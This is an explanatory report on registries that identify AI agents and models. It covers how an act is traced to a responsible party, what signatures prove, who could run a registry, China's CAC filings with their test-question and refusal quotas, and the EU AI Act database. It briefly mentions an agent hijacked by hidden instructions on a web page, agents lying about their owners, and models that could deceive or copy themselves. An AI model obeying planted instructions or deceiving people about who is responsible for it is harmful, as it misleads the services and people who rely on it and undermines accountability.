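# Who should run the registries that identify AI agents and models

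## What a registry of AI systems does and who can run one

A registry of AI systems is an authoritative record that gives each system a unique entry and shows who is responsible for it. Older registries do this for aircraft, companies and websites. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an aircraft's tail number, which people can use to look up that aircraft's maintenance and incident history. Governments, companies, industry groups and non-profits are now building or proposing similar records for AI.

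Much of the recent interest in registries comes from the spread of agents, AI systems that take actions such as browsing, buying or sending messages on someone's behalf. In July 2026 the network company Cloudflare reported that more than half of internet traffic no longer came from humans and that requests from AI agents had risen by over 1,700%, according to Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026). A website's operator often cannot tell whose agent sent a request.

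### What can go into a registry

Most AI products are built on a model, the trained AI itself, and many products can use the same model. A product adds an interface and instructions, and it may switch between models, as ChatGPT has done. An instance is one running copy of an agent or model, with its own task and user. Chan and colleagues treat one chatbot session as roughly one instance. Two instances of the same product can behave quite differently if their users give them different instructions or an attacker hijacks one.

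Registries can also cover the files that AI systems make, such as images and recordings, and incidents in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did.

Models and agents differ enormously in number and lifespan. A developer releases a handful of models a year, so making a public entry for each takes little work. Agents copy themselves, split, merge and vanish, as *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers that work for an agent that exists for 20 milliseconds as well as for one that exists for 20 years. Nobody will register the shortest-lived agents by hand, so software has to label instances automatically. This is easiest to do with the software of the deployer, the person or organisation that puts an AI system into use.

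### From an act to a responsible party

Suppose that over one weekend an agent of unknown origin makes a thousand reservations at small hotels in Lisbon, all under invented names. No guests arrive, and the hotels have turned away real customers. The booking site's log contains the thousand requests and, if the agent presented one, an identifier, which is a name or number that points to one entry in a registry. An investigator would then have to follow five links.

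| Link | What the investigator learns | Record that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Act to instance | Whether one running copy made all the bookings or many copies shared the work | The booking site's log, matched with a registry of agent identifiers |
| Instance to deployer | Which organisation ran the agent and can stop it | The same agent registry |
| Deployer to product | Which of the deployer's services the agent belonged to | A registry of AI products and services, such as China's filing system |
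| Product to model | Which model the product was using that weekend | The product's or agent's entry, if it lists components |
| Model to developer | Who trained the model and may be able to correct it | A registry of models |

The fourth link is easy to overlook. Hadfield and colleagues propose an "agent bill of materials" for this link, which would list the models an agent uses, its evaluations and the company that provides it. Other registries can help indirectly. If the agent had also sent the hotels a forged company letter, content credentials (signed labels that record a file's origin) might lead to whoever made it, and an incident database could show whether hotels elsewhere had reported the same pattern.

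These public records don't include the person who gave the agent its task. The deployer usually knows which account started the instance, but the police may need a warrant to find out. Chan and colleagues describe a similar case in which a user's agent creates several sub-agents, on different deployers' systems, to make scam phone calls. Each sub-agent's identifier points back to the agent that created it, so the police can follow the pointers to the user. They note that identifiers might only save time, since the police could instead ask internet providers to trace network addresses. The scheme also fails if the scammer runs the agent on a private computer or picks a deployer that issues no identifiers. Telephone companies could respond by refusing to connect agents without an identifier, so tracing the user depends on gatekeepers as much as on the registry.

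Tracing can succeed without a general system of this kind. Investigators eventually tied the 2026 cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to agents run by OpenAI. Hadfield and colleagues cite this case but warn that a culprit who covers their tracks would be harder to find. Even a complete chain does not settle who must pay. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that gaps in legal liability remain, especially for model developers.

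### The jobs of a registry

Running a registry involves at least six jobs, and different bodies can do them. Two largely clerical ones are unique naming, which keeps two agents from carrying the same identifier, and lookup, which lets a relying party use an identifier to find the entry. A relying party is anyone who consults the registry to decide how to treat an agent, model or file.

Vetting applicants takes more judgement. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) compares the registries through which programmers share ordinary software. The JavaScript registry npm publishes new packages right after light checks, while CRAN, the registry for the statistical language R, reviews submissions strictly, as Apple's App Store does. A registry can leave vetting to registrars, which check applicants and add them to a registry that someone else may govern.

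Linking an entry to a legally responsible party is a separate task, since even a genuine account may lead only to a username. Arbel and colleagues compare this to the rules that require banks to know who their customers are.

Entries also go out of date, so a registry has to show their current status. Pautsch and colleagues propose that each entry show whether the agent is active, deprecated, retired or revoked, with a date and a reason. Revocation means withdrawing an entry or credential so that others stop accepting it. In the Lisbon case, a prompt revocation on Saturday could have spared the hotels Sunday's bookings. But careless revocation does harm too. The removal of left-pad, a trivial package on npm, disrupted thousands of projects that relied on it. The choice of who runs a registry matters far more because of the power to revoke than because of the power to issue numbers. Pautsch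 and colleagues leave open who should have the authority to revoke an agent.

### What a signature proves

An identifier is only text, so any attacker can copy it. Several registries therefore use public-key signatures. The operator of an agent generates two linked numbers, keeps one secret (the private key) and publishes the other (the public key). To sign a message, the operator's software uses the message and the private key to compute a third number, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed, and nobody without the private key can in practice produce a signature that passes.

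The booking site still has to know whose public key it is using. A registry can solve this by listing each key with its owner's name. Arbel and colleagues design a registry for companies that humans own and AIs run. It would store each company's owners and public keys. An agent acting for such a company would present a credential, which is a signed digital statement about its holder. The other party would then check the signature against the registered key. They expect this to take 100 to 300 milliseconds.

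Web browsers already check sites in much the same way. The site presents a certificate that an authority has signed, and a higher authority may vouch for that one. The chain ends at a root, the body that decides whose registrations count. Arbel and colleagues would make the state, or an authority it designates, the root of their registry.

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular private key signed this exact message, but it doesn't show how the signer behaves. Chan and colleagues list four conditions for trusting an agent's identifier: nobody altered it in transit, its claimed author issued it, it belongs to this specific instance, and the party relying on it trusts the author. Signatures and related techniques can secure the first three. The fourth requires a judgement about people and organisations, and even a trustworthy author can supply wrong information. For example,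 by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, which describes the system and its risks.

All thousand false bookings could thus carry valid signatures. The operator might be a fraudster with a properly registered key, or an honest company whose agent had read a web page containing an attacker's hidden instructions. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, recommends checking the operator's signature, then whether the person's permission covers the exact action, then whether the action falls within the service's own limits, such as a spending cap. A hijacked agent will not keep to its permission, so the service needs limits that it enforces itself.

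Identification also creates privacy risks. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, warns that identifiers could let different services link what they know about one person, such as a job search and a medical condition. A service can often confirm that an agent has authority to act without learning who authorised it. Hadfield and colleagues would therefore use an identifier that works like a licence plate, which means nothing to a passer-by but can be traced through the registry on request. This would hide the user's identity from a service such as a booking site, but whoever holds the registry would still have a great deal of sensitive information.

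### Who can hold a registry

A state agency can make registration compulsory. Arbel and colleagues think the law will eventually have to do so, because voluntary schemes fail in the cases that matter most. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it, a deceptive agent can lie about its owner, and some trading partners would rather not know who the owner is. States also run the official identity systems that an agent's entry could be linked to.

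Estonia's cabinet approved a bill on 12 November 2026 that would let people register an "agent code" with the state for software acting on their behalf, as Teige (2026) reports in *Estonia's Code for AI*. Ilves (2026), in *Built for Delegation*, calls the plan a modest extension of the identity and delegation systems the country already has. The IT company Cybernetica, an architect of Estonia's e-government, called an earlier draft incomplete and potentially dangerous. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, said that registration alone would not make an agent secure, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). Chan's *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* raises two general objections to state-run registries. The state may lack the technical skill, and people may stay away for fear of surveillance or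 censorship.

Chan expects companies to build most of what agents need, since identification makes their own products more useful. The only task Chan thinks clearly requires government is providing access to the systems that verify official identity documents. A company can also move quickly. The main objection is that it may favour its own agents or those of its partners.

An industry consortium spreads control among competitors and can settle on one format. A common format is needed because, according to Forrester's *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack*, vendors and standards bodies are all building slightly different systems for the same purpose. But a consortium answers to its members, who can write the entry rules to suit themselves, and small developers and the public may have no vote.

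A registry run by a non-profit under public oversight is meant to avoid private control. *AICID* (2026), a proposal for identifiers for AI systems that contribute to scientific research, recommends this form so that no single publisher, technology company or government can take over the registry. Publishers, universities, AI developers and others would sit on the board, members would pay annual fees, and anyone could consult the records for free. The proposal is based on ORCID, the existing registry of identifiers for human researchers. But such a body depends on its members' money, and it cannot make anyone register without the backing of a law or a powerful customer.

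The remaining option is a shared ledger with no operator, such as a blockchain, in which many computers keep matching copies of the record and none can alter it alone. Its appeal is that it has no central office to seize or bribe. Arbel and colleagues reject it as slow, hard to govern, and poorly suited to a registry meant to connect AI systems with known humans under state supervision. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which sets out another registry for agents, likewise concludes that a conventional register would be enough. A shared ledger also leaves nobody with a clear duty to correct a false entry.

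### Capture and fragmentation

Any of these holders can fail in two ways. One is capture, in which a government, company or group controls a registry and uses it for its own ends. Suppose the company that runs the registry used by the Lisbon booking site also sells its own travel agent, and applications from rival agents go unanswered for months. The commercial components needed for this already exist. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, describes a system in which "whoever runs the registry holds a switch", because the system checks an agent's identity and authority before the request reaches the website.

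Registries are fragmented when they do not recognise or match each other's entries. Chan compares this to a business that cannot move its profile from Google Maps to Yelp. With three such registries, an investigator would find three unrelated identifiers for one agent, and a revocation in one registry would not affect the other two.

The remedies for fragmentation and capture conflict. A single registry for everyone ends fragmentation but is far more rewarding to capture. Competing registries limit what any one operator can do, though having many of them leaves more gaps between registries.

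The greater danger varies by registry, and four questions help identify it. Who holds the registry, and who pays for it? Whom does it cover, and who can lawfully or practically stay outside? How could someone capture it, or how could it split into records that do not match? What has any overseer, whether a regulator, court or auditor, actually done with it?

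## China's algorithm registry and generative AI filings

China has had a compulsory registry of algorithms since March 2022, and it now lists thousands of products. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs it with its provincial offices. Companies get onto it through a filing (*bei'an*), in which they submit an algorithm or AI service to the authorities and receive a number. The entries describe products and the models behind them, which are the two middle links in a case like the one in Lisbon.

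### The three sets of rules

The registry began with recommendation algorithms, which decide what people see in news feeds, search results and video apps. The rules also cover software that assigns work, for example to delivery drivers. According to DigiChina's translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), a provider has ten working days after launch to submit its name, the type of algorithm, its field of use and a self-assessment. If the papers are complete, officials must issue a number and publish the entry within 30 working days. The provider then displays the number in its app or on its website. It must also report changes within ten working days and, if it closes the service, cancel the filing within 20. Because providers file after launch, these rules alone did not let officials keep a product off the market.

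Rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for synthetic media such as face swaps and artificial voices, followed in 2023. Article 19, which CYRILLA reproduces in English, extends the duty to file to companies that supply the technology behind such services. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* gives the example of Baidu, which has therefore filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its consumer app and website and once for products it sells to businesses. The piece is by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk who interviewed Chinese lawyers about the filing process in 2024.

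The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA, 2023) took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public are exempt. If a service based abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take technical measures against it.

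The 2023 measures only refer back to the 2022 filing procedure. In practice, the CAC set up a second, much more demanding process for generative AI and kept the old one running beside it. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the practice had come first and that formal law might follow.

### Who has to file

All three sets of rules require services with "public opinion properties" or a "capacity for social mobilisation" to file. Roughly, this means services that could shape what many people think or get them to act together. The same wording appears in older provisions on security assessments for online services. The CAC cited those provisions by name in its draft of the generative AI rules, translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Neither the 2022 rules nor the final generative AI measures define the phrase or set a user threshold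 for it.

Chinese officials interpret the filing requirement broadly. Bit Wise found that it generally covers every chatbot and image generator open to the public, including those offered to other programmers through an API (an interface that lets one program use another). Some people in the industry said officials had even applied it to products meant only for business customers.

Whether a product must be filed depends on its audience, regardless of how capable the underlying model is. A simple face-swapping app may need to be filed, while a far more powerful model can stay out of the registry if its developer uses it only in-house. Qian's *China's AI Landscape*, which analyzes more than 6,000 records up to November 2025, notes that internal corporate systems, military research and Chinese companies' overseas operations all fall outside the registry.

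### Three routes onto the lists

English-language accounts often call everything in this system "registration", which hides the differences between three procedures.

| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI filing | Local registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Recommendation, search, ranking and synthetic media algorithms | Public services built on a model that nobody has yet filed | Products that call an already filed model |
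| Who handles it | The CAC's online filing system | A provincial office, then the CAC | A provincial office |
| What officials check | Mostly paperwork | The developer's test results and the model itself | The product's use of the filed model |
| Usual wait | Up to 30 working days by law | Two to five months | Two to three months |

One product may need more than one of these filings, which Chinese lawyers call "dual filing". In a product that combines generative AI with search and ranking algorithms, the search and ranking parts need an algorithm filing and the generative part needs a generative AI filing (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). Bit Wise found that companies typically put generative products through the algorithm filing as well.

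The generative AI lists have grown quickly. By the end of 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted 748 filings and local offices had registered 435 applications, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) gives totals of 796 and 481 for 28 February 2026. The CAC's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives totals of 1,245 and 955 for 31 October.

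Most of the recent growth is in registrations, which cover products that use someone else's model. There were 48 new filings and 46 new registrations in January and February, compared with 133 new filings and 224 new registrations in September and October. The registry is therefore recording more of the links between products and models.

### One application from start to finish

A company in China that has trained its own model and wants to launch a chatbot would usually begin with the algorithm filing. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, worked out what this involves from screenshots in the registry's user manual. The company names each training dataset and its source, states whether the algorithm uses biometric or other personal information, and uploads a security self-assessment. It does not appear to have to submit its code.

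The generative AI filing comes next and goes through the provincial office, in this case Zhejiang's. The attachments include another self-assessment, the service agreement, the rules for staff who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

Most of the work lies in the self-assessment. The current national standard for it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025, and CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) provides an English translation. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

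- Eight concern "socialist core values". They include inciting subversion of the state, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, and violent or pornographic content.
- Nine are forms of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, gender, age or health.
- Five are commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property.
- Seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation or invasion of privacy.
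- Two are inaccuracy and unreliability in services where mistakes are costly, such as medical information.

The company has to check its training data before it tests the chatbot. It must reject any source in which more than 5% of the sampled material is illegal or "unhealthy". It then filters what is left. In a manual check of at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, at least 96% must be clean.

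To test the chatbot itself, the company writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. The bank must include at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the political and discrimination groups, and at least 20 on each of the others. Two more banks, of at least 500 questions each, test when the chatbot refuses to answer. The company draws random samples from all three banks.

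| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Whether answers avoid all 31 risks | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers are acceptable |
| Whether the chatbot refuses questions it should refuse | 300 questions | It refuses at least 95% |
| Whether it answers questions it should answer | 300 questions | It refuses no more than 5% |

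A chatbot can therefore give up to 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass. Without the limit on refusals, a developer could pass by blocking everything political. A general-purpose chatbot has to answer questions about China's political system, history, beliefs and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects.

The company assesses its own model. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's guide to the 2024 draft, points out that the standard is not legally binding and that developers could fake some of the documents, for instance by concealing the data they used. The tests also consist of single questions and answers, so a model could pass them and still comply with a forbidden request when a user keeps rephrasing it. Provincial offices partly compensate by asking for more than the standard does. The technology company NetEase, which sells compliance services, advises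 developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%.

Officials also test the model themselves. The company gives them accounts on the unreleased chatbot, and if they dislike its answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again. This can take several rounds. Lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced some of the testing to other agencies. The lawyers disagreed on whether provincial offices run their own tests or just forward the documents, and practice may vary by province.

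Once the CAC accepts the filing, the company receives its number. The CAC requires a product on the market to show the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number, either in a prominent place or on its details page. Qian puts the whole wait at two to five months for a newly developed model. Beijing officials have since reported an average of two months there, after they began guiding applicants one by one (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). If a second company builds a hotel-search app on the Hangzhou model, it needs only a local registration.

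Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Bit Wise contrasts Angela Huyue Zhang, who cited lawyers' observations that many companies merely register their self-assessments, with Matt Sheehan, who argued that regulators in effect license models by withholding acceptance until they are satisfied. Zhang's description fits the algorithm filing well, but the interviews support Sheehan's view of public chatbots, since officials get access before launch and can stop a release. A company cannot formally fail, but it can spend a long time revising its model and reapplying.

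### What analysts have learned from the records

The public lists have become one of the best sources on China's AI industry. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* combined the synthetic media and generative AI records up to April 2025 and counted 3,739 tools from roughly 2,000 companies. Beijing, Guangdong, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Jiangsu accounted for nearly 80% of them. Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 entries and Tencent had 52, while DeepSeek, whose models drew worldwide attention that year, had three. About 22% of the tools belonged to organisations with some tie to the state. Only 13 foreign multinationals appeared, mostly with features for their existing businesses, such as IKEA's shopping assistant.

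The number of entries is a poor guide to technical strength, partly because local governments pay companies to file. Qian found that dozens of cities in the five leading provinces offered one-time rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) per filing. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. Officials cite the number of local models as a sign of innovation. Some of the regional concentration may therefore reflect which districts could afford the largest rewards.

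A more serious weakness for tracing is that the records follow families of models and almost never show individual versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, two quite different models, share one entry. Qian found only a few developers that refiled after an update, in 2022 and 2023. The CAC likewise reported a change to the details of just one generative AI service in September and October 2026, when more than a thousand were on the list. An investigator could learn that a travel chatbot ran on DeepSeek but not which DeepSeek model it was using on a particular weekend. Processing delays add to the problem, since the date on an entry is often about three months after the actual event.

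The parallel procedures also fragment the records slightly. PengCheng Mind, a large model from a state laboratory in Guangdong, appears in Trivium's data under two numbers with no cross-reference between them. One contains the province, the model's name and a date, and the other is a string of 21 digits. Trivium suspects that the combined list contains some duplicates for this kind of reason. Because the CAC controls both systems, it could match the entries more easily than separate private registries could.

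Few agents appear in these records. Qian found only three entries resembling agents among the systems that state-affiliated bodies had deployed. China is developing separate identity codes for agents.

### What the state learns and what it does with it

The public sees only a small part of each filing. When the CAC released the first 30 algorithm entries in August 2022, most were a single page with six short answers. Weibo, a social media platform, explained its list of trending searches as the sum of search, discussion and sharing popularity, multiplied by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du write that an outsider could almost have guessed this. The entries in Trivium's data are even shorter, giving the tool's name, owner, province, approval date and intended market, and sometimes a brief description.

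The datasets, self-assessments, keyword lists and test questions go only to the authorities. Under the 2023 measures, officials can also require a provider to explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms during an inspection, but officials must keep trade secrets confidential. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot tell how many applicants gave up or what officials objected to.

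Sheehan and Du made a good case in 2022 that even crude disclosure would be useful. Before the registry, officials "didn't know what they didn't know". A basic record of the country's influential algorithms would show them what information they lacked and give them a basis for requesting more. Sheehan and Du compared the registry with China's early attempts to control the internet, which many observers had dismissed as futile. Later events largely support their argument, because within two years officials had moved from reading short forms to testing unreleased chatbots. Trivium asks readers to imagine a similar list of every generative tool open to the American public.

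It is less clear how well officials can use what they receive. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance employees had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the CAC. Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing training data are hard to enforce. One also said that the CAC was struggling with the volume of filings and was considering fully reviewing only high-risk models. The CAC accepted more generative AI filings in the first ten months of 2026 than in all of 2025, so that pressure has probably grown.

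The formal penalties for not filing are light. Under the 2022 rules, a company first gets a warning and time to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, it faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000). The largest local reward for filing is 50 times the maximum fine. Officials can also cancel a filing obtained with false materials, and the generative AI measures allow them to suspend a service.

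Losing access to users is a more serious threat. According to Yin and colleagues, the CAC may take down unfiled services in enforcement sweeps, especially if they have many users or produce illegal content, and app stores must check compliance before they list a product. In July 2026 the CAC reported that the first phase of a campaign against AI abuses had dealt with more than 14,000 products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree. That is almost nine times the number on the two generative AI lists at the time. The figure suggests that many AI products reach the Chinese public without appearing on those lists, though some of the 14,000 may have had only an algorithm filing or been too minor to need one.

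In cases where the product is known, officials acted over content and labels. Prosecutors charged the founder of Alien Chat, an AI companion service, over pornographic material its AI generated. In April 2026 the CAC had local officials discipline the video editor CapCut and two other services for failing to label AI content properly, according to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026). These cases give little evidence of how often officials punish anyone for a missing filing alone.

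### Control of speech

Critics see the registry mainly as an instrument of censorship, and much in the rules supports this view. The generative AI measures ban content that harms the nation's image and require providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values". The Carnegie Endowment (2023) describes information control as a central goal of all three regulations, though it also credits them with limiting price discrimination and protecting workers whose schedules an algorithm sets.

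The national standard sets quotas based on these principles. Each risk in the political group needs at least 200 blocked keywords, each form of discrimination needs 100, and the other three groups need none. The questions that a chatbot must refuse also only need to cover political and discrimination risks. Developers update the keywords at least weekly and the questions at least monthly, which lets them keep up with changes in what the authorities forbid.

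The standard gives much less attention to some dangers that worry AI safety researchers. A February 2024 technical document, on which the standard builds, told developers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons. The drafters removed that passage from the May 2024 version, and the final standard's list of 31 risks does not name these abilities.

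The Chinese government built control of speech into this registry from the beginning, so nobody had to take it over to use it that way. The CAC, which issues the registration numbers, also decides which answers to political questions are acceptable, and developers that want to reach the public have to train their models accordingly. Sheehan and Du conclude that the registry reinforces the Communist Party's position as the final judge of what counts as a risk. Neither the 2022 rules nor the 2023 measures create an independent body to review the CAC's decisions.

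Companies also have some influence. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek were among the drafters of the national standard, so some of the largest applicants helped write the test that they and their smaller rivals take. Their expertise was probably necessary, but large companies can also afford the staff to maintain keyword lists and question banks every week.

Another government could copy the useful parts of this system without the censorship, because a public list of products, the models they run on and the companies responsible does not depend on any political test. The high rate of filing would be harder to reproduce, because Chinese companies file largely to reach app stores and keep their services online. To match it, a government would need similar power to keep unfiled products from the public, and it would have to prevent its officials from using that power to control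 speech.

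## The European Union's database of high-risk AI systems

The European Union's registry has not opened yet, and it will cover far fewer products than China's. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires a database of AI systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and policing. European companies will write their own entries, which nobody has to approve, whereas Chinese officials test a chatbot before they accept its filing.

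The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has to set up and maintain the database, so the cost falls on the EU budget. Under *Article 71* (European Commission), most entries must be public and should be machine-readable. According to *Recital 131* (Mishcon de Reya), the database is meant to help the Commission and national governments in their work and to make AI more transparent to the public.

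### Who must register

The duty to register depends on what a system is for. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. Within each area it lists particular uses, such as ranking job applicants. A general chatbot is not on the list, however capable it is. When the Commission first proposed the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

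The European Commission's *Article 49* divides the duty to register between providers, which develop a system and sell it under their own name, and some of the deployers that use it.

| What is registered | Who registers it | Who can see the entry |
|---|---|---|
| A high-risk system in most Annex III areas | The provider | Everyone |
| A system in a listed area that its provider judges not to be high-risk | The provider | Everyone |
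| A public authority's use of a high-risk system | The authority | Everyone |
| Systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control, and their use | The provider and the authority | The Commission and certain national authorities |
| High-risk systems in critical infrastructure, such as the water supply | The provider, in a national register | Depends on the country |
| A private company's use of a high-risk system | Nobody | Nobody |

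The last row leaves a large gap. If a bank buys software that scores loan applicants, the software's maker has to register it but the bank does not, so a rejected applicant could look up the product only after learning its name elsewhere.

The European Commission treats agents as ordinary AI systems, with no category of their own, so an agent that screens job applicants would need an entry and one that books hotels would not. The database would therefore not help in the Lisbon case. Even a registered agent's entry would describe the product and not its individual instances.

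### What an entry contains

The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, on what appears to be a trial version of the database, describes two steps for registering a system such as software that ranks job applicants. The company selling the software first registers itself and proves its identity, with documents that vary by country. It then fills in an online form for each system before putting it on the market.

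On the form, the company gives the system's name, its purpose, the data it uses and a brief description of how it works. The company also states where in the EU it sells the system and whether the system is on sale, withdrawn or recalled. It attaches the instructions for use and a declaration that the system complies with the Act. Some biometric systems also need a certificate from an outside assessor. The company must keep this information up to date.

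If a city government then uses the software to hire staff, it adds its own entry, linked to the company's. This entry summarises the city's assessment of the risks to fundamental rights and, where the law requires one, its data protection assessment. It may be the most useful part of the database for residents, because it identifies a product used by an institution that makes decisions about them.

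The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists no field for the general-purpose model a system runs on. The Lyon company could name the model when describing the system's components, but it could also switch models without the change being obvious from the entry. China's lists do record which model a system runs on, though only by model family.

### The closed section for policing and migration

Entries for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and the national authorities supervising these uses, usually data protection authorities, can access. The Act does not cover military and national security systems.

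The closed entries also contain less information. A provider does not have to describe the data its system uses, explain how the system works or upload a certificate. A police force leaves out the summaries of its two impact assessments. If a provider has judged its system not to be high-risk, the entry omits the condition the provider relied on, so supervisors would have to ask for it separately.

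Governments have a reasonable case for some secrecy, since a full description of a fraud or border-screening tool could help people evade it. But the rule hides a system's existence as well as its details. People wrongly flagged by such a system are among those who most need the database, and they will find no entry for it. A public entry listing only the tool's name, its purpose and the police force using it would reveal much less than a technical description.

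### When a provider decides that its own system is not high-risk

Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider conclude that a system in a listed area is not high-risk after all, because it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system has to meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs into a common format.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
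- It looks for patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human review.
- It only prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

A system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, so the Lyon company probably could not use this route for software that evaluates applicants on their personal data. Many products are harder to classify. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, tried to classify 106 business uses of AI under drafts of the Act. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not classify the other 40%.

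Nobody checks in advance whether a provider is right to conclude that its system is not high-risk. The provider writes down its reasoning before launch, shows it to the authorities if they ask, and registers the system. Providers have a strong incentive to reach this conclusion, because a high-risk system needs risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and a formal assessment of compliance.

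In November 2025 the Commission proposed to stop requiring registration of these self-exempted systems, as IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to make the Act cheaper to follow. The EU's two data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS, recommended keeping the requirement. They argued that removing it would reduce accountability and encourage providers to claim the exemption without good reason.

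Their view largely won. The deal negotiators reached in May 2026 restored the duty, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. However, Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* notes that providers will have to supply less information than before. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026 and calls the registration of these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

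The same law deleted two fields from the form for self-exempted systems: a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and the list of countries where the system is available. A provider must still name the condition it relies on, so a reader will learn that a company regards its product as "preparatory" but not why. A regulator in Portugal will not be able to pick out the exempted systems on sale there. The drafters seem to have deleted the country field in a hurry, since Article 49 still requires providers in the closed section to fill it in.

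Companies seem to save little work. They still have to write the full assessment, so a summary would have added only a paragraph, and they presumably know where they sell their products.

### New dates and a missing database

The Omnibus also postponed most duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to start on 2 August 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. These products do not go into the database unless they also have a use listed in Annex III.

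One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards for companies to follow. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published just one of the standards by then.

The Omnibus postponed only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, not the duty to register, which is in Section 5. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* concludes that the duty "formally remains applicable" from 2 August 2026. Yet *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* (Henning, 2026) reports that the database will open only in the second half of 2027. Read literally, the law has required companies since August to register in a database that they cannot yet use.

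This probably poses little risk to companies, because it would be hard to punish anyone before December 2027. The article that defines which systems are high-risk is in Section 1, so it does not apply to Annex III systems until then. Neither does the article in Section 3 that exposes providers to fines for failing to register a high-risk system. Still, the legislators could have avoided the confusion by changing one more date.

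Many existing systems will stay out of the database even after it opens. The high-risk rules do not apply to a system that was on the market before the new date unless its design changes significantly. If the Lyon company sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version for years without registering it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, told Tech Policy Press that this exemption gives companies an incentive to launch risky systems early (*EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). In its first years, the database will therefore be a poor guide to what European employers, schools and banks are using.

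### The separate list of powerful models

The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm across the EU market. A model is presumed to belong in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it.

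A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the European Commission decides. The Commission can also add a smaller model to the list, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in these decisions, which makes the list relevant to agents.

Self-classification is much less of a problem for this list than for the database, because the threshold is a number, few companies can afford to cross it, and the Commission can overrule them. But the Act does not specify what the list must contain beyond the models themselves, and it lets the Commission withhold trade secrets.

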